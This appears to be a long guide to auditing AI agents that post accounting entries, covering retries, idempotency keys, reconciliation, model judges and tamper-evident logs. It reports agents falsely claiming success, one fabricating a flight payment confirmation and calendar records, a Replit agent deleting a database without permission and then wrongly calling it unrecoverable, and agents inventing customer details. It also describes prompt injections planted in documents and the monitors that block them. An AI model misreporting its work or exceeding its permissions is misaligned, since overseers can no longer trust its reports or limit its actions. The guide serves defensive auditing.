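Computer scientists call the last line a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. Abrich (2026) found in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* that test authors often check the requested change well but the frame condition poorly. Some of the tests passed a duplicate because they never counted the new records. With a count added, they caught all six duplicates and still passed every correct run.

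A person has to write these tests, because software cannot determine from a tool call that Harrow's equipment belongs in November. Routine invoices can all use one template, with the values filled in from each authorisation.

### An experiment on retries

Agents can also use a postcondition while they work, to avoid posting something twice after a lost reply. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues wrote a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, that checks before retrying:

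1. Send the write with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is clear, accept it.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait briefly and test the postcondition.
4. If the test is true, report success. If it is false, send the write again with the same key. If the result is unknown, wait and test again.

The researchers tried this in August 2026 in a simulated environment. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected four kinds of fault at low, medium and high rates. At the high rate, for example, there was a 35% chance of a timeout after the request was sent and a 25% chance that a completed write would not show up for a while. Each combination of task, fault rate and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

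| Task | Fault rate | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, check first | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The p column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wrapper had no effect. Two of the six results, both on the customer task, narrowly miss the usual 5% standard, although the researchers' summary calls the reduction in duplicates significant in all settings. The drop from 76% to 20% on the invoice task (from 19 of 25 runs to 5 of 25) is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure is about 9% to 39%.

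Testing only whether the right record exists can miss duplicates. On the invoice task at the high fault rate, the agent that retried blindly was scored as successful in 96% of runs, although it had created duplicates in 76% of them.

The experiment probably overstates how much a company would gain from the wrapper. It used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks with postconditions that the researchers wrote by hand. The researchers also instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, which a sensible developer would not do. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking, because in a separate set of runs on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs, against 28% for the full method.

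### When a read-back comes too early

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) later tested the same idea on stronger models and a larger scale, running nine models through 25,930 simulated jobs in which writes timed out, arrived late or arrived twice. The best models already checked before retrying. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, they created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. Adding a wrapper that checked first made almost no difference to them. Claude Opus 5.5 did everything exactly once in 77% of faulty runs, both with and without the wrapper. For the weakest of the four models in that comparison, the share rose from 59% without the wrapper to 62% with it.

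Checking the ledger before retrying fails to prevent a duplicate when the original request is still on its way. Suppose the agent posts Denby's invoice at 10:00:00 and gets a timeout. At 10:00:10 it reads the ledger, finds no entry and posts again. At 10:01:30 the original request arrives, and the ledger now has two entries. The best models created duplicates in 56% of runs with this kind of delay. They created duplicates in 74% of runs when the network delivered a request twice without an error message, since nothing had prompted them to check.

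Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the late-arrival problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Until the original request arrives, a lost request and a slow one look identical to the agent, so an agent that eventually retries after a loss will also retry after a long enough delay. Waiting works if the limit is short and known. Waiting two minutes brought the success rate to 99% when every late request arrived after 90 seconds, but waiting an hour brought it to only 84% when delays ranged up to two hours.

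An auditor who reads the ledger the next morning will normally find both entries. She should still check that she is reading the main database, not a copy that lags behind it, and ask whether any software between the agent and the ledger retries automatically. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of runs with no duplicates or omissions from 72% to 50%, and the model could not detect them.

### Idempotency keys

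The more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, which makes a repeated request harmless. When Li's simulated services accepted a key on every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of the faulty runs without further help. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the original request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by appending "-retry1".

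Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payments company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it to any later request with the same key, even if the result was a server error. If the later request has different details, Stripe rejects it, so an agent can't reuse a key to send Harrow a different amount. However, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and a repeat after deletion counts as a new request. If a payment fails on Friday and the agent sends it again on Monday, Stripe could therefore treat it as a second payment.

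It can also have a geographical limit. Cash App, another payments service, warns developers that its keys apply within one region of its servers, and that a retry sent to another region creates a second payment. Auditors should therefore ask about both limits.

The authorisation's identifier makes a good key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues instead compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the period in which it occurs. Two approved £50 petty cash payments in the same period would then share a key, and the software would wrongly drop one. A retry in the next period, or by another agent, would get a new key, so the software would accept it even if the first attempt had succeeded. Using the identifier gives each approval its own key, which all its retries share. An authorisation for several payments needs a separate key for each payment, such as A7-1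 and A7-2.

### Correcting the ledger

The auditor should ask for a reversing entry rather than ask someone to delete entry 501, because deleting it would remove the evidence of what happened. A reversing entry cancels entry 501 and leaves both entries visible.

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable (Harrow Ltd) | £4,800 | |
| Repairs | | £4,000 |
| Recoverable VAT | | £800 |

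Someone then posts invoice 1187 again to the right account. This takes longer than moving the £4,000 between accounts with a single entry, but anyone who looks up the invoice later will find one complete, correct entry. Denby's duplicate and the £150 delivery charge only need reversing, and Orton's bill only needs entering.

The correction needs its own authorisation because A1 allowed only one entry. Zhang and colleagues treat any later retry or compensating change as a new action that somebody must approve. The manager therefore authorises the reversal and the new entry, the company gives each an identifier, and the auditor repeats the comparison. Entry 501 stays in her report as a corrected mismatch.

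A reversing entry can't recover money that has already been paid. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes a manager at the software company Rubrik who warns that bank transfers are harder to undo than changes to a company's own data. If the company has already paid Denby twice, reversing entry 504 corrects the cleaning costs and records that Denby owes the company £360, but somebody still has to ask Denby for the money. The auditor should check whether a payment has gone out before approving a correction.

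Customer databases usually have no reversing entries, so when an agent overwrites an address, the old one may be gone. A PwC technology specialist recommends running critical updates through a fixed script that also saves the original values in an "undo file", according to IT Brew. A consultant who worked for a cleaning company placed new records in a temporary store, where an employee could undo a change if the software detected a duplicate or signs of overwriting.

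### Control totals

Before comparing entries one by one, an auditor can make a quick check with control totals. Somebody counts the invoices and adds up their amounts before the agent starts, and compares both figures with the ledger after it finishes. The manager authorised four invoices totalling £6,590, but the agent posted five entries totalling £6,920, so something is wrong.

The £330 difference is the £360 duplicate plus the £150 extra, less the missing £180, so it does not identify the cause. If Orton's bill had been for £510, the two totals would have agreed despite all three errors, and only the count would have revealed a problem. The wrong account for Harrow affects neither the total nor the count.

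Suppose instead that the agent posts all four invoices but swaps two of the amounts, recording £1,250 for Harrow and £4,800 for Calder. The count is still four and the total is still £6,590. If the company pays from the ledger, it overpays Calder by £3,550 and underpays Harrow by the same amount.

A separate total for each supplier would catch the swap, and a total for each account would catch the repairs entry. As the auditor adds more subtotals, the check gets closer to comparing individual entries. A single total is still useful because it takes a minute and can run every day. A mismatch always needs explaining, but a match rules out only errors that change the total.

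### Checking against orders, deliveries and outside records

None of these checks tests whether the authorisation was correct, so they can't detect an invoice that the manager should not have approved. Detecting one requires a record that does not depend on her decision.

In three-way matching, the company compares the supplier's invoice with the purchase order, which sets out the agreed items and prices, and with the delivery record, which lists what arrived. Suppose the company ordered two printers from Harrow at £2,000 each before VAT, and Harrow billed for both, but the warehouse recorded only one. The manager saw only the invoice and authorised £4,800. The agent recorded that amount correctly, but the company so far owes only £2,400 including VAT. The invoice matches the order on price and quantity, but the delivery record shows that a printer is missing.

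The method works best for goods. Telephone service has no delivery record, so the company has to check Orton's bill against a contract. Small companies often have no purchase orders either. The three documents also need to come from different people, because an agent that can create orders, delivery records and invoices could make all three agree on the same mistake.

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same events and explaining every difference. A supplier's statement is especially useful because the supplier prepares it from its own books. Denby's statement would list one invoice for £360 where the ledger has two. Orton's would include the invoice that the agent missed, and Harrow's would have no delivery charge. The auditor could find all three errors without seeing any authorisations.

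Statements also expose some faulty authorisations. If a fraudster sends an invoice in Harrow's name and the manager approves it, the real Harrow's statement won't include it. If Denby emails the same invoice twice and the manager approves both copies, an idempotency key won't prevent the second entry because each approval has its own identifier, but Denby's statement will list the invoice only once. The auditor should request statements using contact details already on file, since a fraudster could also send a false statement.

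Some differences come from timing rather than error. A payment sent on 30 November may be missing from a statement dated the same day because it had not yet arrived. The auditor should list such items and confirm that they appear on the next statement.

The bank statement covers only money that has moved, and it can match a ledger that is wrong. If the agent records Denby's invoice twice and the company pays twice, the ledger and the bank statement will both show two payments of £360. Denby's next statement would show the extra £360 as a credit.

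The table shows which checks would find each problem, assuming the company has orders and delivery records for these purchases and that the orders don't name an account.

| Problem | Entry-by-entry comparison | Count and control total | Three-way match | Supplier statement | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment posted to repairs | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Invoice posted twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
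| Invoice not posted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the bank has paid it |
| Invented delivery charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two suppliers' amounts swapped | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forged invoice that the manager approved | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

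## How far to trust the agent's own report or a second model's check

Neither the agent's own report nor a second language model's check can replace comparing the stored record with the instructions. Both take less effort, since the agent already reports what it has posted and a second model can read through its work in seconds. A second model does have some legitimate uses.

### When the agent reports success

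A false success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the stored data contradicts that claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false successes in two collections of recorded runs.

The larger collection held 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the customer-service test, by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed 1,730 runs, according to the test's comparison of databases. Advani searched the last message of each failed run for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". The agent claimed success in 616 runs, admitted failure or handed the job over in 753, and used ambiguous wording in 361. Human labels on 200 of the clearer cases matched the phrase search 91.5% of the time.

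The second collection came from AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. An AppWorld agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Automatic tests then check what it changed in the apps. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agents wrote "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%.

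That percentage is a share of the failures. An auditor who reads "Invoice 1187 is booked" doesn't yet know whether the run failed, so she needs the share of success reports that are false, which she can estimate from Advani's counts.

| Tasks | Failed runs in which the agent claimed success | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 47% | about 12% |
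| Telecoms | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld | 75.8% | about 71% |

The first three estimates assume that every successful run ended with a claim of success, and they leave out the ambiguous messages. The AppWorld figure is high partly because the models tested, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA 3, are old and failed most of the tasks. A current invoice agent should do much better, since an agent that fails less often has fewer chances to claim success falsely. But if even one success report in fifty is false, the auditor can't tell from the reports which entry to correct.

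Reports of failure were far more reliable. The AppWorld agents wrote "fail" 454 times, and every one of those runs had failed. When an agent reports that it could not post an invoice, a company should therefore check whether it completed part of the job, then act on the report.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed τ²-bench runs, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these runs it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The telecoms figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks could check the result independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one task area worked that way.

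Coding agents misreport their work too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues that looked for misaligned behaviour in 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes it found, rather than of all sessions.

### A payment that the agent never saw

A false report can also spread into other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three models routine office and personal tasks. In one, the agent had to book a flight through a web browser and add it to the user's calendar.

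The agent clicked the "Pay" button. The browser tool returned a message advising it to take a snapshot to see what had changed, but the agent only waited, then reported seeing a payment confirmation. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and reported seeing the reservation details. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

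Anyone who later doubted the agent's message could not confirm it by checking the calendar, because the agent wrote both. The same problem could arise with invoice 1187 if the agent failed to post it but marked the manager's email as processed. An auditor should check who wrote a record before using it to confirm a report.

An agent can also wrongly report that something is impossible. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, without his permission. It then told him that nobody could restore the data, but Replit restored it from saved checkpoints. A Replit spokesman told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated the claim. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before answering. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand, or overwritten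 what was left. After a harmful change, the company using the agent should ask whoever runs the database what they can recover.

### A second model as judge

Plain code can't decide which account "book this as usual" refers to, so a person or a language model has to interpret the message. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and the rule-checking tool AgentPex uses one.

Advani tested whether judges could detect false successes, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates the false success as more suspicious scores 1.

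Five models judged 295 customer-service runs under several sets of instructions. Some versions included a checklist, some removed the agent's closing message, and one supplied the full task specification, including the expected actions. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. A company that used this judge to flag the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% if it chose the same number of runs at random.

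Confident wording, such as "your refund has been processed", seems to explain part of this. Advani also compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure. Neither kind had completed the task, so a judge that looked only at results would have rated them the same. The judges instead rated the run with the admitted failure as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs.

On AppWorld, where the judges saw a list of software calls and no closing message, the best score was 0.54, close to what guessing would give. This is weaker evidence than the customer-service result, because a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5. All 200 runs in the test were failures, and the agent had claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered no every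 time and rated both halves alike.

A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to accompany false success, and the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious contained 72% of the false successes. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. Its score also fell from about 0.83 to below 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs to examine first.

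The five judges were not the newest models even when the study appeared, and current ones may do better. They also had to infer the result from a transcript, without seeing the database. A judge can do well when it can see the evidence and the question is narrow. In one of the safety institutes' tasks, an agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook. The judge looked at the call that sent the email, found no attachment, and marked the step as failed. Baek and colleagues had given the judge 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each task, factual where possible, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software).

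### What it costs to check every action

A company can also have a model approve each action before it takes effect. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of this on τ-bench with two small open models. In the basic design, the agent acted alone. In the checked design shown below, the same model also planned each step and then reviewed the proposed action against the company's rules. If it rejected the action, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections in a row the program let the last version through.

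| Model and tasks | Completed: alone | Completed: checked | Completed without a violation: alone | Completed without a violation: checked | Text processed, compared with alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

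Checking made little difference to the number of completed tasks. Its main drawback was the extra computing it required, although some of the extra text came from the planning step. The benefit was also small, because most completed tasks still included a violation.

The rejections themselves seem to have done little harm. Across the checked designs, runs with a rejection and no software error succeeded 18.7% of the time, against 21.3% for runs with neither a rejection nor an error. Sah and colleagues emphasise how rarely the agents recovered after a rejection, but these agents rarely succeeded at all.

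The researchers also report that the checker stopped 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden actions in the retail tasks. That figure is hard to reconcile with the violations in nearly all of the model's completed retail runs. Fewer than 1.5% of checked runs reached the three-rejection limit, so the limit can't explain the violations. Most of them were invented customer or order details, which the checker may not have recognised as violations. In one unchecked run, a customer hesitated to give her details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the software accepted the lookup.

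Sah and colleagues propose using plain code to reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier lookup. For invoice 1187, the software would reject a supplier number that the supplier search had not returned. This check needs no second model, but it would not stop the agent from picking the wrong supplier from the search results, and Sah and colleagues did not test it.

### A model plans and plain code decides

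A company can go further and use a model only to turn the request into rules, which plain code then enforces. Shavit (2026) built such a system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*.

Before the agent opens any document, a model reads the user's request and the list of available tools and writes a plan, called an intent graph. The plan lists the tools the job should need, any values the request fixes, and any steps that must come in order. Because the plan is already written, text in a document can't extend it. Plain code then compares each of the agent's calls with the plan, which takes about six microseconds.

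Suppose the manager asks the agent to record Harrow's invoice as office equipment. The plan would allow the agent to search for the supplier, view the list of accounts and make one posting to office equipment. If the invoice includes a notice that Harrow's bank details have changed and the agent tries to update them, the code blocks the call because the plan doesn't include that step.

Shavit replayed recorded runs of an older agent on AgentDojo, a test in which some documents contain planted instructions. Without protection, the planted instructions succeeded in 45.7% of attacked runs. With the full system, the estimated rate was 3.3%. The list of allowed tools alone reduced the rate to 10.2%.

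But the full system flagged 40% of harmless tasks. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool the plan had left out, and rules about the order of steps caused many more flags. Shavit then let the agent look up the user's own data freely, dropped the ordering rules, and had a second model review only the calls the code had flagged. This model was given the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the documents, so text planted in a document could reach it only if the agent had copied it into a call. It let through 7 of the 28 harmless calls it reviewed and none of the 226 harmful ones. After these changes, the system still flagged 21% of harmless tasks.

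The replay assumes that a blocked agent gives up, so it may overstate the protection. The older agent was also unusually easy to mislead. When Shavit tried GPT-5.2 without any protection, it followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs.

For checking records, the larger limitation is that a plan can enforce only what the request specifies. About 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans left every value open. If the manager writes "office equipment", the code can block a posting to the repairs account. If she writes "book this as usual", the plan either leaves the account open or relies on the planning model's guess, which the code will enforce even if it is wrong.

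### When the judge sees a summary

A judge checking a long job often sees a condensed version of it. Several steps may appear as a single action, another agent may return only its result, or the software may have cut the early history to save space. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how this affects the verdict. They showed seven models each recorded run from four collections, first in full and then condensed.

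When steps were merged, the judges lost 31.0% of the verdicts they had got right with the full record. The loss was 30.9% when another agent's work was hidden and 20.3% when the history was cut. Restoring the missing evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

These losses include cases in which the judge declined to give a verdict, which is often the right response to missing evidence. When judges were told simply to give a verdict on runs with merged steps, 15.8% of their previously correct verdicts became wrong and 0.7% became no verdict. When they were told to cite evidence first and decide whether it was sufficient, 10.6% became wrong and 24.0% became no verdict. An auditor should prefer the second method, despite its higher combined rate, because she can mark an entry as undetermined and check it herself.

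Some verdicts were lost because the models were inconsistent rather than because evidence was missing. In a smaller test, asking two of the models again with the same condensed record recovered between 22% and 33% of the lost verdicts.

A second model checking invoice 1187 should therefore receive the manager's original message, the PDF and the stored rows, read back after the entry was made. A summary such as "supplier matched, invoice posted" leaves out the account, and if the agent wrote the summary, the check again relies on the agent's own report.

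### Two checkers that make the same mistake

If one model misses some errors, a company may add another. Suppose each checker misses 10% of wrong entries. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the errors that got past the first:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Together they miss 1%, or 10 of every 1,000 wrong entries. But models often fail on the same cases. If the checkers' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if both always miss the same entries), then

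chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With ρ = 0.56 and two miss rates of 10%, the formula gives

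0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09 ≈ 0.06

So the two checkers together miss about 60 of every 1,000 wrong entries, six times as many as the simple multiplication suggests.

Buying the second model from a different company may not help. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly between providers (0.42) as within one provider (0.40). The leading models' errors correlated much less with those of small open models (0.07). The small models were right only 66% of the time, but a checker that misses 34% of errors can still be useful if they are different from the ones the first model misses.

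| Second checker, added to one that misses 10% | Correlation | Missed by both, per 1,000 wrong entries |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10%, independent | 0 | 10 |
| Misses 10%, another leading model | 0.56 | about 60 |
| Misses 34%, a small open model | 0.07 | about 44 |

The small model does better in this calculation, but it would probably also flag a great many correct entries, which somebody would have to check. The correlations come from judging answers, not invoices, so the table shows how much dependence can matter but doesn't predict the results for a ledger.

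Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. People also disagree on many of the items, so the models' errors may be less correlated where the right answer is clear. They are probably no less correlated on an ambiguous message like "book this as usual".

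If the agent took "as usual" to mean the usual treatment for this supplier and posted the equipment to repairs, a similar model reading the same words is likely to approve the entry. A checker's miss rate on planted errors may therefore understate how often it misses the agent's real errors, because those are errors a language model has already made.

A second check is better if it uses evidence other than a model's reading of the same text. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues this for panels of judges, and mentions a system that consults a logic program when five models split three to two. For invoices, this evidence could be a purchase order or Harrow's own statement. A company should consult it even when the models agree, because they can all be wrong together.

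### Where a model check is defensible

A second model can reasonably turn a manager's message into fields, provided that it works from the message and the invoice without seeing the agent's entry. Plain code then compares those fields with the stored record, and a person resolves any difference. Hiding the entry prevents the model from copying the agent's choice, though both may still misread the message in the same way. If the model can't tell which account the manager meant, it should be able to report that the message is unclear.

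A model can also rank entries for human review, or hold an unusual posting until someone has looked at it. Its mistakes then do little harm, as long as the auditor's sample can still include entries the model rated safe. A model can also answer narrow questions about evidence that code can't easily read, such as whether the attached scan is Harrow's invoice 1187. For amounts, dates and account codes already stored as fields, plain code is cheaper and gives the same result every time.

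A checking model's approval is not enough to mark an entry as verified, and the share of entries it flags is a poor estimate of the agent's error rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and the checker misses 10% of the wrong entries and flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 18 wrong entries and 49 correct ones, which suggests an error rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. A person who reviews all 67 will find 18 of the errors, but the other two are among the 933 entries that the checker passed.

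## What the audit trail must contain

The agent posted Harrow's equipment to repairs in entry 501, but an auditor may not look at that entry until the following March. By then the manager has probably forgotten the invoice, the vendor may have replaced the model, and a colleague may have edited the supplier list. The auditor has to work out what happened from the audit trail, an ordered record of who asked for, approved and made each change. The company keeps this record in a form that shows whether it was later altered.

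### Rebuilding one entry

| Question | What the trail needs | Best recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the entry? | The manager's user account and the time | Approval software |
| What did she ask for? | The full text of her message, and the version of any standing rule in force | Approval software |
| Who approved it, and how many times could it take effect? | The approver, the fields on her screen, the uses allowed and the uses taken | Approval software |
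| What acted on it? | The agent's own identity, its settings, and the model's name and version | The program that runs the model |
| What did it read? | Copies of the documents and of every tool's reply | The program that runs the model |
| What did it send? | The complete tool call | The program that runs the model |
| What changed? | Every affected row, before and after | The database |

All these records should carry the identifier A1.

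The copies should include the text that software extracted from Harrow's PDF. If the extraction turned £4,800 into £480, an auditor who had only the PDF would wrongly blame the agent. Once she has found an error, she can use the model version to look for the same error in other entries by that version.

The trail should also include refusals. When the agent moved the Harrow entry to December because the November books had closed, a log of successful writes would have contained only the December entry, without the reason for it. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording every authorisation decision, whether or not an action follows. This would help with Orton's bill, which the manager approved but the agent never posted, because a log of actions would not mention it.

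Agents' logs often lack the most useful fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded test runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. With general rules, the program flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because it could not tell an approved action from an unapproved one. These were research logs, and a finance department's may be better.

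### What a shared account hides

flashdba's *The Audit Trail Was Your Ground Truth. It Isn’t Anymore* tells of a regulator who asks why a company changed a customer's account tier and credit limit, and who was responsible. The database log has the exact time, the old and new values, and the name of a service account (a login for software rather than a person). An AI agent had been using that login. The blog names no company, so the story is an illustration and not evidence of how often this happens, but the weakness is easy to reproduce. For entry 501, the log might contain this line:

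```
30 Nov 14:23:07   svc_finance   INSERT   journal entry 501
```

If the invoice agent, an expenses agent and the nightly depreciation job all log in as svc_finance, the auditor can't tell which of them made an entry. The log line also doesn't show who requested or approved the entry, which model the agent used, or which documents it relied on.

Giving each agent its own login, as Microsoft does with its Payables Agent, identifies only the agent. The database should also store the session number and the authorisation's identifier with each change. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) suggests separate fields for the agent that acted and the person it acted for.

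Some of the agent's reasoning is also lost. Nobody can inspect the model's computation afterwards, and running the model again may give a different answer. flashdba says the reasoning is lost because it existed only inside the model, but the program around the model can save whatever text the model wrote between tool calls. That text may help an auditor find where a job went wrong, although it is the agent's own account of what it did. The manager's message, the extracted text and the tools' output are better evidence, and software can save all of them.

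### Who writes the log, and where it sits

The model should not write the log, since it can misreport what it read or did. The program that runs the model, which Shah and Kathrotia call the harness, handles every message, tool call and reply, and can copy each one into the log without the model's involvement.

The log must be kept in a store that the agent has no permission to change. An ordinary folder on the agent's machine is unsuitable if one of the agent's tools can edit files. Ideally, the people who run the agent can't change the store either. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's record of itself may be useful for monitoring but can't settle a dispute with an outsider. They propose that each party record its own part. The ledger would then log the request it received, which the auditor can compare with the request the harness logged.

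*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) similarly distinguishes self-recording from independent recording. The independent recorder might be a gateway, a separate program that all the agent's requests pass through, and it would sign its records with its own key. Sharif says that such a recorder has no incentive to leave anything out, but the company that runs it might have one.

For high-risk systems, Sharif would require one record before the agent changes any outside data and another afterwards. The first shows that a person or system made a decision before the write. If the harness crashes during the write, the second record will be missing, and the auditor will know to check the ledger for a half-finished job.

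### A hash chain with three records

Separate storage does not stop an administrator from editing the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each record includes a hash of the one before it:

previous hash in record n = SHA-256(record n − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into a 64-character code, called a hash. Each record contains the previous record's hash, so its own hash depends on the whole chain up to that point. The table shows a chain for entry 501, with invented four-character hashes for readability.

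| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Hash of the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves A1: Harrow 1187, office equipment, £4,800 | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | Agent sends A1 to the ledger with the account "repairs" | 3f9a | c27e |
| 3 | Ledger stores entry 501 in repairs | c27e | 81b4 |

Suppose somebody later changes "repairs" to "office equipment" in record 2, so that the mistake seems to have come from the ledger. The hash of record 2 becomes, say, 5d10. Record 3 still contains the original hash, c27e, so a program that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

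A careful forger would also put 5d10 into record 3. This makes the chain consistent again, but the hash of record 3 is no longer 81b4. The forgery can be detected only if someone outside the forger's control has kept a copy of 81b4. Sharif recommends storing a closing hash for each session in a separate system that accepts additions but no changes. The company could also email the latest hash to its auditor every evening. Without an outside copy, anyone who controls the store can rebuild the whole chain or delete the last few records, and the chain will still pass the check.

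With an outside copy, the chain proves that nobody has altered the records since the company deposited the hash, but not that the records were true when they were logged. If faulty approval software logs an approval that the manager never gave, the chain preserves that false record.

The chain also does not prove that the log is complete. It links only the records in the log, so an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap. Entry 505, the £150 delivery charge, might never have reached the log. To find missing records, the auditor has to compare the log with the database's own list of changes and ask for an explanation of any change that has no record.

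The order of events in two different systems is harder to establish. Suppose the agent posts an invoice at 14:23 and the manager approves it at 15:00, but the approval software's clock is an hour slow and records 14:00. The approval and the entry agree in every field, and the approval appears to have come first. *Signed Decision Records* calls this correspondence without precedence, because the two records match but don't establish which event happened first. It proposes that the approval software create an unpredictable code at the moment of approval. The ledger rejects any entry without the code and stores the code with the entry it accepts. The entry must then have been posted after the approval, even if a clock is wrong. Each code must work only once and must expire, or an old approval could cover new entries.

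The chain also protects only what the company puts in it. To protect privacy, Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores hashes in their place, including a hash of the values in each tool call. An auditor can use that hash to confirm that a saved copy of the call is genuine, but she can't read the account from the hash itself, so the company has to keep the originals in a separate, restricted store. She could still find the account by hashing the call with each of the company's two hundred accounts until one matched, so a plain hash is weak protection for short values. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashes that need a secret key. Sharif's format also requires the agent's version but not the model's name, although a vendor can change the model without changing anything else.

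### Faults that a log of tool calls misses

Suppose the agent's memory contains the condensed note from an earlier example, "Harrow's bank details have changed", with a new account number but no mention of the invoice it came from. In January the agent reads the note and updates the supplier record. A log of tool calls records one update by an agent with the right permission, but doesn't link the new account number to the invoice.

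Shah and Kathrotia propose a log in which the harness writes a record whenever information moves between the text the model is working on, the session's history, the long-term memory and the outside world. These transfers include reading a document, condensing a history, saving a note, passing work to another agent and restoring an earlier state after an error. Each record identifies what went in and what came out, with their sources and how far the company trusts them. It also lists the approval in force and how often the agent has used it. An auditor can follow these records back from the changed bank details to the invoice.

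The researchers tested the design on 240 prepared runs, of which 120 were sound. The other 120 contained planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs of each:

- planted instructions with a forged source label
- a summary that dropped one of the user's constraints
- a memory that lost its source when the software condensed it
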